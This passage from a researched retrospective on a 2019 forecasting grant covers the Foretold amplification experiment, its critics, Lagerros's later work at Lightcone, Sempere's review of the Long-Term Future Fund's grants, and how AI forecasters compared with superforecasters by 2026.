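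The cost estimate has problems in both directions. It leaves out the time the team spent organising the experiment, which must have been considerable, because someone had to write the questions, explain the scoring and edit the comments. The team estimated that a forecaster spent about 30 minutes on a claim, which in quite a few cases was longer than Van Nostrand spent, so two forecasters would use more time than she did. The 120% figure must depend on few people answering each question, a lower value for an hour of their time, or both. On the other hand, Van Nostrand guessed that the forecasters' comments had saved her up to an hour on some questions. Without them, her research would have cost more, and the forecasters would look cheaper by comparison.

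Those comments could also have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Van Nostrand read evidence the forecasters had chosen, so her conclusions may have moved towards theirs even though she had not seen their probabilities. The team recognised this and planned to repeat the method on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments.

Lagerros's original plan relied on forecasters' time being cheaper than researchers' time, but in this trial the forecasters cost more than the researcher whose conclusions they were predicting. Gooen pointed out that Van Nostrand's time was fairly cheap compared with that of other people the method might serve. If an evaluator's time cost three times as much and everything else stayed the same, the forecasters' relative cost would fall to 40% and the ratio would rise to 2.2. The ratio would pass 1 once the evaluator's time cost about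 37% more than Van Nostrand's. But everything else probably wouldn't stay the same, since an AI safety researcher's conclusions may be much harder to predict than those of someone checking a history book.

### Objections and planned fixes

Lawrence Phillips, a commenter on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, objected to how the team had measured value. The team had asked forecasters to predict Van Nostrand's whole distribution, but the benefit-cost ratio counted only the probability they put near its mean. A forecaster who put everything on the mean would score better than one who correctly predicted how uncertain Van Nostrand would be. Phillips thought the team was being too hard on itself by emphasising the ratio, and that the agreement between the forecasters' distribution and Van Nostrand's was more interesting.

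Gooen admitted that this part of the design had been confusing. He defended the ratio by arguing that Van Nostrand and the forecasters were both estimating some correct value, and that a measure of cost-effectiveness should compare how close each came to it. But he did not consider the ratio very important, and saw the experiment mainly as a test of a structure that others could use for more important questions.

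Phillips was right about the mismatch. The crowdworkers, for example, beat the researcher's priors on one measure but did worse than them on the other. Gooen's defence would be stronger if the team had known the correct value. The team used the researcher's own mean instead, so her answers were bound to score well, and a forecaster who understood the history better would have lost points for disagreeing with her.

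Another commenter suggested that the network group might predict Van Nostrand well because of shared bias, without being closer to the truth, if both she and people around EA tend to doubt conventional wisdom on some topics. The commenter expected this to explain only a small part of the result. Gooen replied that he did not claim the work got much closer to the truth, only that it could help people deliberate.

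One critic asked why the method should be called amplification. A busy researcher with 100 questions could hire ten people, give each of them ten, and pay them based on how useful their work was. The critic argued that judging research is usually easier than doing it, and that the employer could reward a clear explanation or a warning about her own biases. A forecaster who thinks the evaluator is wrong, by contrast, earns money only by predicting her mistake. Gooen replied that a visible average lets forecasters learn from one another and compete, and that accuracy statistics can help improve a standard process in a way they can't for informal hiring. These hopes are reasonable, but the experiment had no group of hired researchers to compare with the forecasters.

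The team had plans for several of these problems. Future forecasters could give their own opinion as well as predict the evaluator's. A forecaster who predicted her well but still disagreed might know something she did not, and would get more weight. Several evaluators could share the judging, and a "distribution buddy" could interview Van Nostrand and turn her views into curves. The team also wanted to change the bonus, because a forecaster who shared a useful fact improved the average she was trying to beat. One idea was to show a comment to half the forecasters and pay its writer according to how much better that half did.

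It had no such remedy for the possibility that the easiest questions to hand over are the least important. It gave the example of an investor whose forecasters always predict that she will turn a startup down. They might be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one investment that brings in most of her profit.

### Reception and later history

LessWrong users nominated the results post for the site's review of 2019, in which members vote on that year's posts. One reviewer called it the most serious practical attempt at amplification they could remember, though they did not find the results very surprising. Another called it a baby step and hoped others would go further. Among voters with at least 1,000 karma, the site's measure of reputation, the post tied for 84th place out of 116. On the EA Forum, a reader of *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* wanted to see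 the same set-up tried for grantmaking, one of the uses the team had suggested.

No public record shows that the team repeated the experiment with its planned fixes. The closest successors resembled it only loosely. According to the list of posts linking to the EA Forum copy of *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a competition in July 2020 invited LessWrong users to amplify a prediction about AI researchers and safety concerns. In November 2020, forecasters in another experiment predicted how many upvotes small altruistic projects would receive. They could partly distinguish more popular projects from less popular ones, but were generally too optimistic.

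Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build software for researchers. Its later work included Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertainty. In June 2026, he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI would keep Guesstimate and Squiggle running, but would formally shut down Foretold, which had not worked for some time.

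## Lagerros's move to Lightcone and later evidence on the grant

Lagerros seems to have published no forecasting research after the December 2019 posts on the Foretold experiment. He also made at least one Foretold notebook where people could predict which 2018 posts LessWrong would choose for a book. It appears without a date among the short posts on his LessWrong account, now named Bird Concept. LessWrong reviews each year's posts about 12 months after the year ends, so the notebook probably dates from the winter of 2019–20.

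A year later he was organising parts of the review himself. In December 2020 Bird Concept posted a thread where users could commit to writing reviews, and in January 2021 he announced a weekend of review writing, forecasting and co-working. The next day he posted polls where readers could estimate the probability that each of 26 claims from the 2019 posts was true. He was still working on forecasting, but as one part of a LessWrong project. These events suggest that he was working with the LessWrong team by then, though he could have run them as a volunteer. His posts give no starting date for a staff job.

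### Work at Lightcone

The LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). Habryka, its founder and chief executive, explained in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021) that he no longer thought a healthy website was enough to improve the long-term future. The team had already built grantmaking software, held a retreat for 60 to 70 people and opened an office in the San Francisco Bay Area for organisations with similar aims. One group now worked on the website and another on a "campus", a physical centre for the community.

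Lagerros was at Lightcone by September 2022. In *How my team at Lightcone sometimes gets stuff done* (2022), he called it the organisation where he spent most of his waking hours, and listed his team's rules. One person made the final decisions, nobody worked remotely, and colleagues could interrupt almost any meeting to get a quick answer. In a later comment, a colleague wrote that "Jacob was running things on his team at the time", so he probably led it. Another comment, on the LessWrong copy of the post, discusses the working habits of the "campus team", which suggests that he was describing that team.

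In *How I buy things when Lightcone wants them fast* (2022), Lagerros described getting ten custom beds from Japan in a week, after every supplier had first quoted him two to three months, and 1,000 square feet of hardwood flooring in three days. By November 2023 he was also working on the LessWrong website, where he announced a new feature called Dialogue Matching. The following month he opened a thread for feedback on the site.

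Lagerros does not appear to have published a reason for leaving forecasting. His later writing is mostly about AI. In a comment collected in *All of Bird Concept's Comments + Replies*, he argued that cheap machine labour would make near-total surveillance possible. He found this terrifying for private life, but thought it might help rivals reach agreements because both sides could consent to monitoring by an AI auditor. In another comment, he said he preferred the word "guarantee" to "provable safety" because any proof about an AI system depends on assumptions.

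According to an unconfirmed listing, Lagerros received $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 to prototype hardware-based guarantees on AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one design of this kind. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, which encrypts and signs data so that the chip's owner can prove how the chip was used without revealing private information. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Lagerros's posts do not show whether he was still at Lightcone by then or what he was working on in 2026.

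### The connection with Habryka

When Habryka recommended the grant in April 2019, he had led the LessWrong team since 2017. The first sign of Lagerros working on a LessWrong project is from December 2020, 20 months after the recommendation, and the first clear evidence that he worked at Lightcone is from September 2022. Habryka declared possible conflicts of interest with other 2019 grantees, but not with Lagerros.

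In a comment on his EA Forum profile, jacobjacob mentioned a bounty that he and Habryka had offered together for a systematic list of social movements and what became of them. The comment is undated, so it is unclear whether the bounty came before the grant. Nothing in these documents indicates that a job was under discussion when the fund made its decision.

### Sempere's review of the fund's grants

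In 2021 Nuño Sempere, one of Lagerros's co-authors on the Foretold experiment, did the kind of follow-up that Habryka had said the committee had no time for. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had by then had at least two years to produce something. Gooen, who had received one of the April grants, suggested the project. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done it already.

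He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, compared what he found with the purpose of the grant, and mostly worked alone. His aim was to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He graded 23 grants:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
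| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), with about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it disappointing at first. He then reasoned that it might be about right for a fund that backs risky projects in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures.

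The last category is the biggest uncertainty and holds more than a third of the money. If Sempere's expectations were fair and all six of those grants went well, the success rate would be 74%. Leaving them out gives 11 out of 17, or 65%. He first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that the work existed and was unpublished or hard to find.

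The table does not show a grade for Lagerros's grant. Sempere kept most of his verdicts private because they were speculative and because he thought a bad public review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared the full version with some of the fund's members. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 over perceived conflicts of interest. Lagerros's grant could be one of them, since he and Sempere had worked together, but Sempere did not name the five.

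The two verdicts Sempere published give some idea of his standard. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000 and did better than expected because his average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere admitted that the real test was whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or wider social change, which he could not measure. Vyacheslav Matyuhin's $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow did as well as expected, mainly because the centre had survived and become financially independent.

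By that standard Lagerros would have been fairly easy to assess, since he had published the Dictionary, the question database and the experiment under his own name. But a search like Sempere's is much better at finding output than at showing whether anybody used it, and use was the weak point of the question tools. Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did significantly better than others. This slightly supports the decision to fund Lagerros, who had been working on forecasting with money from two other funders.

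### AI systems as forecasters

In his 2019 application, Lagerros assumed that good forecasts had to come from people, and that the people who could make them were hard to reach. By 2026, good forecasts on many kinds of question no longer had to come from people.

The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally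 accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, where a machine can look up plenty of past data. AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events, where past data help less. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on these too, the first time a named system had done so.

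The comparison has a serious weakness. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates how they would do on newer questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The results from Metaculus are less favourable to the bots. Its professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, with the widest margin in the last. A team of professionals is harder to beat than the median superforecaster. The bots also ran on models more than a year older than those in the July 2026 results, so the comparisons are a poor guide to the current gap.

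In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to update the Metaculus figures. He extended the trend for ordinary models to July 2026 and added nine months of progress for systems built for forecasting. That put the best bots at about 31 points and the professionals at 36. The bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, so they would close the gap in a little under six months. Several people in the field told him that the nine-month adjustment was too small.

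Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Luck matters a lot over so few questions. Partway through the summer tournament, the same bot was around 40th, and only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Alexander judged the best bots slightly better than the best humans at finance and slightly worse at everything else, but thought the two groups were too close to separate clearly.

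### The 2019 aims and cheap forecasts

Bots that only match superforecasters still give researchers access to more forecasts, because they are much faster and cheaper. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an answer of 7% with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Alexander wrote that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

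This serves the grant's main aim of saving researchers' time. It also makes the number of questions Lagerros and Goldhaber had in mind more affordable. At $8 each, the 1,400 questions at the low end of their estimate would cost $11,200, less than half of the grant, and the 42,000 at the high end would cost $336,000.

Amplification could also benefit. An AI system doesn't need a prize and will work as hard on the hundredth claim as on the first, even if the evaluator is very unlikely to check it. But neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup tests whether an AI system can predict what a particular researcher will conclude.

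Writing good questions is still hard, though less so than before. The superforecaster's answer about colds varied with an ambiguity in the wording, and Alexander had to turn a charity's broad ambition into a number and a date before he could ask anyone. But he pointed out that an AI forecaster has no bet to win, and so no reason to exploit a loophole in the rules. A researcher can ask it to answer the question she meant, even if nobody could ever settle it, which would have helped with questions like the one about Othello. However, nobody can score the answer to a question that can't be settled, and scores are the reason for trusting these systems.

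Trust in these systems is weakest on the questions that matter most to people who study existential risk. The published tests mostly cover questions that resolve soon, and Alexander noted that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. He asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Lagerros had become interested in similar verifiable agreements. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had put much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he concluded that the question was probably not one the systems were good at.

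He may well be right, but a low chance of success would not make the work pointless, since a funder needs to know how much the work raises that chance. Alexander also admitted, however, that he had rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. Making forecasts cheaper does not solve this problem, and Lagerros's private platform would have faced it too.

The aim of offering useful work to aspiring forecasters has fared worst. A well-calibrated student with spare time now competes with a program that costs $8 to use. People may keep an advantage on questions about AI itself, but only those who know the subject well would have it, and the project was meant to save their scarce time.
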